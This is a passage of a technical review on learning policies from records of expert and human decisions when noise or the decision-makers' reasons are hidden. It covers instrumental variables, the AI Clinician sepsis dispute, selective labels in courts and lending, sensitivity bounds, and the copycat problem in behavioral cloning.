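Comparing a clone with an instrument-based policy also helps detect hidden noise, because the difference between their actions estimates the average noise in each state. In the drone example, the clone does nothing and the instrument-based policy outputs $-X/2$, so the difference correctly estimates the average gust as $X/2$. The estimate's accuracy depends on the quality of the instrument.

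### Hidden noise and hidden knowledge together

The expert may also know things that the imitator doesn't, such as seasonal patterns in ticket demand. Shao and colleagues handle both problems at once. Let $u_t$ be what only the expert sees and $n_t$ the noise that nobody sees. The recorded action is

$$a_t=\pi_E(s_t,u_t)+n_t,\qquad \mathbb{E}[n_t]=0.$$

The imitator's target is again an average of the expert's policy, given the history $h_t$:

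$$\pi_h(h_t)=\mathbb{E}[\pi_E(s_t,u_t)\mid h_t].$$

Taking the average of the recorded action for a given history gives

$$\mathbb{E}[a_t\mid h_t]=\pi_h(h_t)+\mathbb{E}[n_t\mid h_t].$$

A clone trained on histories learns the whole right-hand side, including the noise it can predict from the past. To remove the noise, assume that $n_t$ is independent of noise from $k$ or more steps earlier. Then average both sides over everything that could have followed the older history $h_{t-k}$, written $g$ for short:

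$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[a_t\mid h_t]\mid g\big]=\mathbb{E}[\pi_h(h_t)\mid g]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[n_t\mid h_t]\mid g\big].$$

The older history is part of the newer one, so averaging in two steps gives the same result as averaging once:

$$\mathbb{E}[a_t\mid g]=\mathbb{E}[\pi_h(h_t)\mid g]+\mathbb{E}[n_t\mid g].$$

The older history says nothing about the current noise, so the last term equals $\mathbb{E}[n_t]$, which is zero. Moving everything to one side, and writing $g$ out in full again, leaves

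$$\mathbb{E}[a_t-\pi_h(h_t)\mid h_{t-k}]=0.$$

Every term except the policy comes from the recordings. The policy can still use the full history to infer $u_t$, while the older history acts as the instrument.

Their algorithm, DML-IL, first trains a model to generate the $k$ steps that could follow an older history. It then trains the policy on generated histories instead of recorded ones, since the recorded steps contain the same noise as the recorded action. "DML" stands for double machine learning, a technique that limits how much errors in the first model distort the second. One version splits the data so that the policy trains on recordings that weren't used to train the first model.

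The gap between the expert's total reward and the imitator's is at most

$$T^2\,(c\,\epsilon\,\nu+2\delta).$$

Here $\nu$ plays the same role as $\kappa$, and $\delta$ measures how much of the expert's private information the history fails to reveal. More recordings can reduce $\epsilon$ but not $\delta$. The proof assumes that the absolute value of total reward is at most $T$, so the gap can't exceed $2T$ even without the bound. For a task of 500 steps, the bound therefore improves on $2T$ only if the bracket is below 0.004. It is less useful for predicting performance than for showing what makes imitation harder.

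### Ticket prices and simulated robots

Shao and colleagues tested DML-IL on a toy ticket-pricing task and three simulated robots (Ant, Half Cheetah and Hopper). Each imitator learned from 40 recordings of 500 steps. In the pricing task, the noise from operating costs had a standard deviation of 1, and the expert's margin could range only from −1 to 1. The robots had to match a changing target speed, which the expert knew and the recordings omitted. The researchers rescaled the recorded positions by the target speed so that the imitator could infer that speed from past movement. The robot tests therefore show what DML-IL can do when the history contains the missing information, which may not be the case in other tasks.

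They compared DML-IL with behavioral cloning, with a version of cloning that uses histories (BC-SEQ), and with ResiduIL, which they adapted to use older histories as instruments. Both kinds of cloning scored close to a random policy on the pricing task and failed to learn meaningful policies for the robots. Using histories didn't help while the noise remained. ResiduIL removed much of the noise but couldn't infer the season or target speed, because its policy uses only the current state. DML-IL earned the most reward on all four tasks.

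DML-IL's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer. When the noise lasted 20 steps in the pricing task, DML-IL did about as well as ResiduIL, because history from 20 steps earlier gives little information about the current season.

The results also depend on the method used to solve the moment condition. Two other published solvers, DFIV and DeepGMM, did badly on the Ant robot, and only DFIV did well on ticket prices. Shao and colleagues attribute the poor results to unstable training and the large number of variables.

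### If the noise doesn't simply add

The derivation fails if the noise changes the action in some other way. In the drone example, suppose a gust to the right doubles the pilot's correction and a gust to the left cancels it, so that $A=-X/2\cdot(1+W)$. The average action is now −1 when $Z=1$ and 0 when $Z=-1$. The pilot's real policy, $-X/2$, no longer satisfies the moment condition, but $-1/2-X/2$ does, although it steers left when the drone is on course.

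Shao and colleagues argue that assuming additive noise is reasonable for wind acting on aircraft and for costs measured in money, but not for much of healthcare. The noise has to be additive only in its effect on the action, and it can affect the state in any way. Without this assumption or a substitute for it, the recordings generally determine only upper and lower limits on the expert's policy.

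Even with additive noise, the condition may not determine a unique policy. The drone example has two starting positions but three later positions. Unless we assume that the policy is a straight line, we have two equations for three unknown actions, and infinitely many policies satisfy them.

### How long does the noise last?

DML-IL also needs a value for $k$. The sliding window of Tagor and colleagues relies on a similar limit on how far back hidden influences reach. If $k$ is too small, the older history is still correlated with the current noise and isn't a valid instrument. For example, suppose the drone's starting position agrees with the direction of the gust three quarters of the time, because the wind was already blowing. The instrument formula then gives a slope of −1/6 instead of −1/2.

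Shao and colleagues measured this effect by running DML-IL with values of $k$ too small for noise lasting 10 steps. The table shows average reward, scaled so that the expert without noise scores 1 and a random policy scores 0. The last column follows from how they generated the noise.

| $k$ given to DML-IL | Half Cheetah | Ticket pricing | Correlation between noise $k$ steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
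| 10 (correct) | 0.718 | 0.618 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.721 | 0.555 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.690 | 0.394 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.347 | 0.324 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.275 | 0.108 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.066 | 0.9 |

Half Cheetah tolerated a moderate error and then lost half its reward between $k=6$ and $k=5$. Performance on ticket pricing fell steadily from the start. The Half Cheetah scores had standard deviations between 0.12 and 0.31, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

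A very large $k$ keeps the instrument valid but makes it weak. If the drone's starting position shifted its later position by only 0.1 metres, the instrument formula would divide by 0.1, and any sampling error in the numerator would grow tenfold. An error of 0.05 would then change the slope from −0.5 to 0 or −1. Shao and colleagues prove that $\nu$ never falls as $k$ increases. If the noise never fades, as with a wind that blows steadily throughout every flight, no value of $k$ makes the instrument valid.

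They think the data generally can't confirm that a chosen $k$ is right, so someone who knows the task has to supply an upper limit. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, try to find $k$ from the data. They first showed that ResiduIL and DoubIL get much worse if the noise affects three consecutive actions instead of two. Their method then tests past states as instruments one by one, starting with the most recent. For each one, it finds a policy whose errors average zero given that state, then checks whether the errors are completely independent of it. An invalid instrument can pass the first step, but the errors should still depend on it in some other way, such as varying more after some states than others.

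The test picked the right state in over 80% of cases across the noise distributions tried, and in about 90% for the two robots. But it provably can't work if all relationships are linear and all noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), because the errors then pass the test whether or not the instrument is valid. Anyone using the test has to assume that their task isn't linear with Gaussian noise.

With the state chosen by the test, their versions of DoubIL and ResiduIL beat the originals and behavioral cloning on the lander, Half Cheetah and Ant. They also beat cloning when the recordings contained no hidden noise, especially with few recordings. Cloning isn't biased in that case, so part of their advantage probably comes from something other than removing hidden noise. Zeng and colleagues warn that the method may do worse if the noise pattern changes over time. For example, a past state that is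 old enough in a light breeze may be too recent in a storm.

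## How do missing reasons distort policies learned from records of human decisions?

Hospitals, courts and banks keep records of what their staff decided and what happened afterwards. Behavioral cloning copies these decisions and needs only the situations and the actions. Finding a better policy than the staff's also requires the outcomes, because it involves estimating what would have happened if the staff had decided differently. Staff often act on reasons they don't record, and the missing reasons cause different problems for copying decisions than for improving on them.

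### One hospital, four policies

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital sees 1,000 patients with the same disease, half severe and half mild. The doctors can tell which cases are severe but don't record it. They treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. Among severe patients, 30% die with the treatment and 50% without it. Among mild patients, 5% die with it and 10% without it.

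| | Severe | Mild | All patients (the only column in the log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 120 of 400 died | 5 of 100 died | 125 of 500 died (25%) |
| Untreated | 50 of 100 died | 40 of 400 died | 90 of 500 died (18%) |

The treatment helps both groups, but in the log it looks harmful, because the doctors gave it mostly to people who were more likely to die anyway.

A clone can't tell severe patients from mild ones, so it copies the overall rate and treats each patient with probability 1/2. On average it treats as many people as the doctors did, but 150 of the treatments go to mild patients instead of severe ones. Treating 100 severe patients saves 20 lives and treating 100 mild ones saves 5, so an average of 22.5 more patients die under the clone than under the doctors.

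A program that trusts the recorded outcomes does worse. It compares 25% with 18% and treats nobody.

| Policy | Expected deaths among 1,000 patients | Death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody, as the log suggests | 300 | 30% |
| Clone that treats half at random | 237.5 | 23.75% |
| The doctors | 215 | 21.5% |
| Treat everyone | 175 | 17.5% |

The clone isn't trained on deaths, so the log can't lead it to a wrong conclusion about whether the treatment works. It loses only the doctors' skill in choosing whom to treat. But without data on deaths, it also can't learn that treating everyone would be better. The program that uses the outcomes could in principle learn this, but because severity is hidden, it learns the opposite.

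The distortion can also go the other way. If surgeons operate only on patients strong enough to survive an operation, and nobody records strength, surgery will look better than it is.

The clone's own records would be more useful than the doctors'. Its choices don't depend on severity, so they would in effect form a randomised trial. Its log would show about 17.5% deaths among the treated and 30% among the untreated, which are the true death rates if everyone or no one were treated.

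### The model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong. Neural networks predicted deaths best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical model. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.

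Another program in the project learned readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. An admissions system that used the rule might have sent them home. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and rejected the networks because nobody could see what else they had learned.

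Here the log recorded the reason for the decision, asthma, but the model had no data on the care that followed. It correctly predicted how often people with asthma die when they get the usual care, but the hospital needed to know how often they would die without it. Caruana (2022) notes in the talk slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that a model of this kind is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

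In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 recorded variables. They used a model that adds up a separate curve for each variable, plus terms for a few pairs of variables, so that a person can inspect every part. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than those of the other methods they tried, and it again assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. A person can fix this by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk.

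But the person making this correction has to know that the pattern is wrong, and the data don't show that or how large the correction should be. The asthma pattern was easy to spot because it would surprise any doctor. The model also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and Caruana and colleagues only suspect that early or aggressive care explains these two.

### The AI Clinician

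Projects that learn whole treatment policies face this problem at every step. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used reinforcement learning, which looks for the actions that lead to the most reward. Doctors treat sepsis, which is organ damage caused by the body's response to infection, with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but disagree about the doses.

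The researchers took 17,083 intensive-care admissions from one hospital and summarised each patient's condition every four hours. They sorted the summaries into 750 states, and the possible doses into 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. A patient who was alive after 90 days scored 100 points, and one who died scored minus 100. They used these records to estimate how each dose combination moved patients between states, then calculated the policy with the highest expected score.

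They tested the AI policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. Its estimated value was 84.5 points, compared with 56.9 for the doctors, and mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the AI's. On average, the AI recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave.

Both results came from patients whose doctors had chosen treatments for their own reasons, not because the AI recommended them. The hospital example shows how each kind of evidence can fail.

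The estimated value used *importance sampling*, which reweights the recorded patients so that they resemble the patients a new policy would have produced. If $\pi_b$ is the doctors' policy and $\pi_e$ the one under evaluation, a patient with states $s_t$ and treatments $a_t$ gets the weight

$$w=\prod_t\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

In the hospital example, consider the policy of treating nobody. Treated patients get a weight of 0, and untreated patients get 1/0.5 = 2 because the doctors left half of all patients untreated. The estimated death rate is 18%, but the true rate is 30%. If the log contained severity, the weights would be 1/0.2 = 5 for the untreated severe patients and 1/0.8 = 1.25 for the untreated mild ones. The weighted deaths would be 50 × 5 + 40 × 1.25 = 300 in 1,000, which matches the true rate. The formula works only if $s_t$ contains whatever the doctors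 acted on.

In the same example, comparing patients by how closely their care matched a policy gives the wrong ranking. Patients whose care matched "treat nobody" died 18% of the time, and the others died 25% of the time. For "treat everyone", the numbers are reversed. The comparison therefore ranks "treat nobody", the worst of the four policies, above "treat everyone", the best.

### The dispute over its scores

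Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed something like this in the published results. In most of the 500 versions of the original paper's model, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors.

They also tried to rebuild the system with one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones, using 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. For one patient, their version recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. They attributed this to the scoring method, which counts deaths against the doctors even when care was good, while a policy can avoid that penalty by recommending something different in difficult cases.

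In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) reply that the no-drug score is misleading because it counts only the healthiest patients, but deny that the AI's score has the same fault. They argue that the doctors' policy scored lowest of the three even though it was closer to giving no drugs than the AI's was, and that a method that rewarded inaction would have produced an AI that recommended no drugs. They also object that Jeter and colleagues used a different model on a small part of the data, and that one patient proves nothing.

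The objections to the rebuilt system are fair, and the argument about inaction is partly convincing. If sicker patients get more vasopressor for unrecorded reasons, this should lower the score of a policy that recommends more of it. But the AI also recommended less fluid, and the same bias raises its score for that. The reply doesn't show that patients whose doctors agreed with the AI were as ill as the other patients.

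Some of the missing reasons may have been in the original hospital records and disappeared when the researchers summarised them. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure collapses and recovers after a vasopressor within four hours. A summary of those four hours can show normal blood pressure and a dose of vasopressor, so a program could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues concede that four-hour summaries are coarse and call them a compromise with the available data. They describe the system as a proof of concept that needs prospective trials before anyone uses it on patients.

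### How little of the data counts

Several of the AI Clinician's developers had already helped document these weaknesses. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) learned treatment policies from the records of 19,275 sepsis patients in the same public database. These policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all of these patients aggressively and many had died, so the program estimated that a treatment doctors rarely tried might be better.

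They found that an obviously bad policy could look good in both kinds of evaluation. With one standard form of importance sampling, never treating anyone appeared to beat every other policy. When they plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended and the actual dose, the learned policy produced a U-shaped curve with the lowest mortality at a gap of zero. So did random doses and no treatment, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get larger doses, and most of the dose categories were tiny compared with the largest, so all three plots mainly showed that patients who got large doses died more often.

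The evaluation also used very little of the data, because a patient has a weight above zero only if the doctors' choices matched the policy's at every step. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 matched, and they stayed in intensive care for 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with the usual 13. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients. A high score can therefore depend on a few patients with short stays, even without any bias from hidden reasons.

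Grouping patients into states also caused trouble. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the first policy on only 26% of treatment choices. At least some of these groupings must have discarded information that mattered for treatment.

They didn't test whether the database contained every reason the doctors acted on, and they say that statistics alone can't establish this. Researchers can measure the damage from missing reasons in a simulator, where the true outcomes are known. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a 2019 experiment in which Oberst and Sontag learned a sepsis policy from simulated records with hidden confounders. Estimates from those records made the policy look good, but it did badly when they ran it in the simulator. Limited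 data also contributed to the failure, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden confounders.

### Outcomes that a decision prevents anyone from seeing

In the hospital log, every patient has an outcome, but court records lack outcomes for some defendants. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial or keep them in jail, and the court learns whether the defendant would commit a crime or miss their court date only if they are released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the name *selective labels* for this problem, in which an outcome is recorded only where the human's decision allowed it to happen.

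The hospital has the same difficulty estimating how likely each patient is to die without treatment, because it sees that outcome only in untreated patients. Of those, 18% died, and a model trained on them predicts 18% for everyone because the patients look alike in the log. But if the doctors had left their 500 treated patients untreated, 200 of the 400 severe ones and 10 of the 100 mild ones would have died, which is 42%. Similarly, a model trained on released defendants may underestimate the risk of the jailed ones if judges jailed those defendants because of something they noticed in the courtroom.

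Missing outcomes make some programs harder to check than others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from his work for a company that made small loans. When a program rejected an applicant whom a loan officer had accepted, the repayment record showed who was right. When the program accepted someone the officer had rejected, there was no loan and so no repayment record. Stricter programs were therefore easy to check, but programs that would have lent to more people were not.

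Statisticians often correct for unrepresentative samples by giving more weight to under-represented cases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that such methods often fail with selective labels, even without hidden confounders. One likely reason is that judges may jail every defendant of a certain type, leaving no released defendants of that type to reweight.

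Kleinberg and colleagues studied this problem in 2018 by comparing New York City judges' pretrial decisions with a rule that jails the defendants with the highest predicted crime risk. They estimated that the rule could cut crime by 14.4% to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail 18.5% to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The lower figures assume the worst about hidden reasons, which is that every defendant the judges jailed would have committed a crime if released. The calculation relies on the court's random assignment of cases to judges.

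Even so, a better score on crime doesn't prove that the judges made mistakes, because they may have been pursuing other goals. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) reanalysed the New York data with a method by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that allows for judges' own preferences and for information missing from the data. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan studied 758,027 of the city's decisions and found that at least 32% of judges made decisions inconsistent with maximising expected utility, or choosing what was best by their own standards.

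A study by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), which D'Amour reviews, avoids part of the problem by randomly assigning each case either to a human who sees an AI's recommendation or to one who doesn't. The two groups should contain the same share of people who would default if given a loan or reoffend if released. If one group has more recorded defaults, its decision-makers must have refused fewer of the would-be defaulters, so the groups can be compared despite the missing outcomes.

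The method doesn't test whether the humans had unrecorded reasons, and it doesn't need to for this comparison. Those reasons do matter if the AI decides alone. The data then give only a range for its performance, because nobody knows what would have happened to the people the humans refused but the AI would accept.

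## What can still be concluded from records of human decisions when the reasons are missing?

A log with missing reasons can still rule out some conclusions. *Sensitivity analysis* assumes a limit on how strongly the hidden reasons influenced the decisions, then calculates the best and worst results that fit both the log and that limit.

### How much could hidden reasons change the result?

The odds of treatment are the probability of getting it divided by the probability of not getting it. A common assumption is that hidden reasons multiply or divide a patient's odds by at most $L$, compared with all patients who look the same in the log. In the hospital example, half the patients got the treatment, so the recorded odds are 1. The doctors treated 80% of severe patients (odds of 4) and 20% of mild ones (odds of 1/4), so the true $L$ is 4, though this can't be calculated from the log.

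Other methods test particular forms of hidden influence one at a time. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (2017) argues that nobody can try every form, whereas a limit on how far hidden factors can shift the odds of a decision covers every form within that limit at once.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, turn the limit into a range of importance-sampling weights. If $e$ is the recorded probability of the treatment a patient got, the patient's correct weight lies between

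$$1+\frac{1}{L}\Big(\frac1e-1\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad 1+L\Big(\frac1e-1\Big).$$

With $e=1/2$ and $L=4$, the weights run from 1.25 to 5. The worst case for treating everyone gives each of the 125 recorded deaths a weight of 5 and each of the 375 survivors a weight of 1.25:

$$\frac{125\times5}{125\times5+375\times1.25}=\frac{625}{1093.75}=57.1\%.$$

Swapping the weights gives the best case, 156.25/2031.25 = 7.7%. If nobody is treated, the 90 deaths and 410 survivors among untreated patients give a death rate of 450/962.5 = 46.8% at worst and 112.5/2162.5 = 5.2% at best.

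These ranges are wider than they need to be. The treated group has to stand in for all 1,000 patients, so its weights should add up to 1,000, not 1,093.75. Scaling them down to 1,000 would give survivors a weight of 1.14, which means the doctors treated such patients with odds of 7, above the limit of 4. Kallus and Zhou call their range sharp, meaning that no narrower range is valid. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, and the hospital example supports them. Their formula gives the largest weight to the worst $1/(L+1)$ of outcomes and the smallest to all others. With $L=4$, 100 of the treated patients who died get a weight of 5 and every other treated patient gets 1.25, which adds up to exactly 1,000.

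| Policy | Death rate, weights scaled afterwards | Death rate, weights adding up to 1,000 | True death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 7.7% to 57.1% | 15.6% to 53.1% | 17.5% |
| Treat nobody | 5.2% to 46.8% | 11.3% to 45.0% | 30% |

Under this limit, we can't tell from the log which of the two policies is better, because the log is equally consistent with the actual hospital and with a world where treating nobody is better.

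A much smaller $L$ is enough to make the log inconclusive. Suppose the treatment does nothing and 215 patients would die with or without it. If the doctors treat 125 of them and 375 of the other 785, they produce exactly the recorded numbers. The odds of treatment are 125/90 = 1.39 for the patients who would die and 0.91 for the rest. We can therefore conclude from the log that treating everyone is worse than treating nobody only if we know that $L$ is below 1.39.

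The log can't determine $L$, so someone has to choose it. Kallus and Zhou suggest removing recorded variables one at a time to see how much each changes the odds of treatment. In their medical data, most variables changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, but a few, such as age, had a larger effect. The method helps only if the hidden reasons are no more important than the recorded ones. In the hospital, severity was the main reason for treatment, so a comparison with minor variables would have been misleading.

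### Choosing a policy for the worst case

Kallus and Zhou use these ranges to choose the policy with the best worst-case result relative to a baseline, such as current standard care. If $L$ is large enough, the chosen policy can't do worse than the baseline, apart from sampling error.

The baseline may still be bad. In the hospital example with $L=4$, the method keeps the baseline whether that is treating nobody or treating everyone. Hess and colleagues instead minimise the worst-case outcome. Their rule would treat nobody, because 45.0% is below 53.1%, although this is the worst policy in reality. They describe the two goals as equivalent, but in this example the goals lead to different choices when the baseline is treating everyone.

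Kallus and Zhou tested their method on hormone replacement therapy. An observational study suggested that it reduced coronary heart disease by 40% to 50%, but researchers stopped the hormone arm of the parallel randomised trial early because heart disease had increased. The results may have differed because women who chose hormones also had healthier habits.

Kallus and Zhou used the method to learn policies from 48,458 women in the observational study, then scored the policies on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was blood pressure plus an artificial bonus for treatment, which represented its other benefits. When the bonus was small, standard methods did harm, while the robust method avoided harm by treating few women or none. With a moderate bonus, the robust method did better than treating nobody for some values of $L$, while standard methods still did harm. With a large bonus, the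 robust method's caution made it do worse than a standard method.

Hess and colleagues' direct formula avoids an unstable numerical search for the worst case and makes the most precise use of the data. In simulations where the true $L$ was 6 and the robust methods were given this value, their policy improved on a random one by 0.89 points, compared with 0.40 for Kallus and Zhou's method and 0.09 for a standard method. With $L=2$, the standard method did best. They also took data from a randomised stroke trial, deliberately removed certain patients, and then deleted the blood pressure readings that had determined whom to remove. Their method produced the best policy and did best at $L=24$. They knew this value was best only because they had the trial's results, which a hospital with only a log of past decisions wouldn't have.

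*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives direct formulas for the worst-case outcome and the worst-case improvement on a baseline. It also bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one by either measure. These newer methods estimate the worst case more reliably, but they still rely on an assumed $L$.

### Long series of decisions

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows that a small hidden influence on each decision can add up to a huge distortion. Its limit on this influence compares two patients with different hidden reasons, rather than one patient with the average. The same hospital therefore has a factor of 4 ÷ 1/4 = 16 by this definition, so a value of $L$ from one method can't simply be used in another.

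In their example, a hidden coin decides the outcome and treatment has no effect. Suppose the outcome is whether a patient recovers, and at each step doctors treat patients who will recover with probability 2/3 and other patients with probability 1/3, which is a factor of 4 by their definition. Of the patients treated at the first step, 2/3 recover. Among patients treated at all of ten steps, the odds of recovery are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, to 1. The useless treatment appears to save nearly everyone who receives it at every step, and more data wouldn't correct this.

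The range of possible weights grows in the same way. If $L$, as Kallus and Zhou define it, is 4 and the recorded odds are 1 at every step, the largest weight is 4 times the smallest after one decision and 1,024 times after five. Even with $L=1.2$, the largest weight would be about 11 times the smallest after 13 decisions, the usual length of stay in Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis data.

The problem is manageable if hidden reasons affect only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues argue that a doctor may decide whether to give a sepsis patient antibiotics on arrival partly because of an unrecorded illness, while later treatment follows standard protocols. In a simulator where the first decision had a hidden factor of 5, their bounds still ranked giving antibiotics above withholding them for any assumed factor up to 5.6. A simpler method, which multiplied or divided the weights by the factor,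 could do so only up to 1.75. Using these bounds still requires knowing which decision is affected and that the later ones aren't.

### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Random assignment of cases can provide information that no limit on the odds can. Suppose the hospital assigns each patient at random to one of two doctors. Doctor A treats 90% of severe patients and 30% of mild ones, and Doctor B treats 70% and 10%. Together they produce the same log as before. Doctor A treats 60% of the patients assigned to him, and 20.25% of his patients die, counting both treated and untreated. For Doctor B, the figures are 40% and 22.75%.

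The two groups of patients are alike, so the extra treatment explains the difference in deaths:

$$\frac{20.25-22.75}{0.60-0.40}=-12.5.$$

Using the assigned doctor as the instrument, we can estimate that treatment reduces the risk of death by 12.5 percentage points, even though severity is still missing from the log.

The result applies only to patients whom Doctor A would treat and Doctor B wouldn't. Here, half of them are severe, so the result matches the average for the whole hospital. If both doctors treated 80% of severe patients but A treated 40% of mild patients and B none, the formula would give a reduction of only 5 points, which is correct for mild patients but doesn't measure the effect on severe ones.

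The calculation also relies on three assumptions:

- Assignment is random, so neither doctor gets sicker patients.
- The doctor affects the patient's survival only through this treatment. If Doctor A also spots complications sooner, the formula credits the treatment with lives that A's attention saved.
- Doctor A treats every patient whom B would treat. Suppose instead that only A would treat 30% of patients, all mild, and only B would treat another 10%, all severe. A's choices save 1.5 lives per 100 patients and B's save 2, so the formula says that treatment raises the risk of death by 2.5 points, although it helps everyone.

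Random assignment can also narrow the range when outcomes are missing, as with jailed defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90% of randomly assigned defendants, and 20% of those released commit a crime. If the judge had released everyone, the crime rate would be between 18% and 28%, because anywhere from none to all of the jailed 10% might have committed a crime. This range requires no assumption about why the judge jailed them.

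### Testing whether humans know something extra

The log can sometimes show whether hidden reasons exist. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, treat each human decision as a prediction and look for pairs of cases with identical recorded variables. If the human knows nothing relevant beyond those variables, swapping the two decisions should improve accuracy as often as it reduces it. The test swaps the decisions in each pair with probability 1/2, repeats this many times, and counts how often the shuffled decisions are at least as accurate as the real ones.

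Alur and colleagues tried it on the records of 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors decided whom to admit, and a standard score based on nine variables estimated each patient's risk. Admitting a patient counted as the correct decision if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

The doctors' decisions were correct 55% of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 was correct 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with the doctors' 99%. But in 1,000 pairs of patients with the same values for all nine variables, swapping the two patients' decisions made them less accurate in 42 pairs and more accurate in 2. Such a result would occur by chance with a probability below 0.001. The doctors therefore seem to know something that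 the nine variables don't capture, even though the simple rule is correct more often.

This test assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome, which Alur and colleagues list as a limitation. In the hospital log, treated patients die more often, so the test would correctly detect hidden knowledge. But doctors who gave a harmful drug at random could produce the same log without any hidden knowledge. Admission could also have affected the outcomes of bleeding patients, since doctors can more easily perform a procedure on someone already in hospital.

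*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose actions are meant to change students' outcomes. The adapted test checks whether an adviser's action is related to the student's later outcome after accounting for the recorded data. According to the paper, such a relationship is necessary for expert targeting but does not prove it.

### A person's intention as evidence

If people act on hidden information, their intended choice reveals some of it. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl illustrated this in 2015 with a casino that has two slot machines. Hidden conditions affect both which machine a player prefers and how often it pays out. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), players on either machine win 15% of the time when they follow their preference and 30% of the time when they are assigned a machine at random.

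The machines look equally good, so a program that compares their average payouts learns nothing useful. In simulations by Bareinboim and colleagues, standard learning algorithms did no better than guessing on a casino of this kind. But suppose half of all players prefer each machine. The 30% average for a machine combines the 15% won by players who prefer it with some rate $q$ for those who prefer the other one, so

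$$0.30=\tfrac12(0.15)+\tfrac12 q,\qquad q=0.45.$$

Players should therefore choose the machine they don't want. The general rule is to pick the action $a$ with the best expected result given the intended action $x$:

$$a^*(x)=\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}[Y_a\mid X=x],$$

where $Y_a$ is the result if the person takes action $a$.

The same calculation shows the value of a doctor's judgement. In a randomised trial at the hospital, 30% of patients would die without treatment and 17.5% with it. Combined with the log, these figures imply that treatment lowers deaths from 42% to 25% among patients the doctors would treat, and from 18% to 10% among the others. If the hospital has enough medicine for only 500 patients, a program that ignores the doctors can't do better than the clone that treats half at random, so on average it loses at least 22.5 more patients than the doctors would. Bareinboim and colleagues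 describe this as a trade-off between autonomy and optimality.

With more than two options, a trial and a log no longer determine every value, so someone has to record the intention before randomising the action. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) objects that overruling a doctor or patient is often impossible or unethical. Doctors also have to form their intention before they see the program's recommendation, because otherwise they may just repeat it.

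## Why do imitators that see the past repeat their last action?

Hospital and court records mislead a program because they lack the reasons behind the decisions. An imitator can also fail because the record contains the expert's own past actions. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) explain this copycat problem with a car at a traffic light.

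The driver brakes while the light is red and accelerates once it turns green. Suppose a recording contains 50 decisions to brake followed by 51 to accelerate. A policy that ignores the light and repeats the previous action gets 99 of the last 100 decisions right, and its only mistake comes when the light changes. It does equally well on recordings held out of training for testing, because other drivers also stick to one action for many steps. But when the policy drives, the previous action is its own, so if it starts with the brake on, it keeps braking and never moves.

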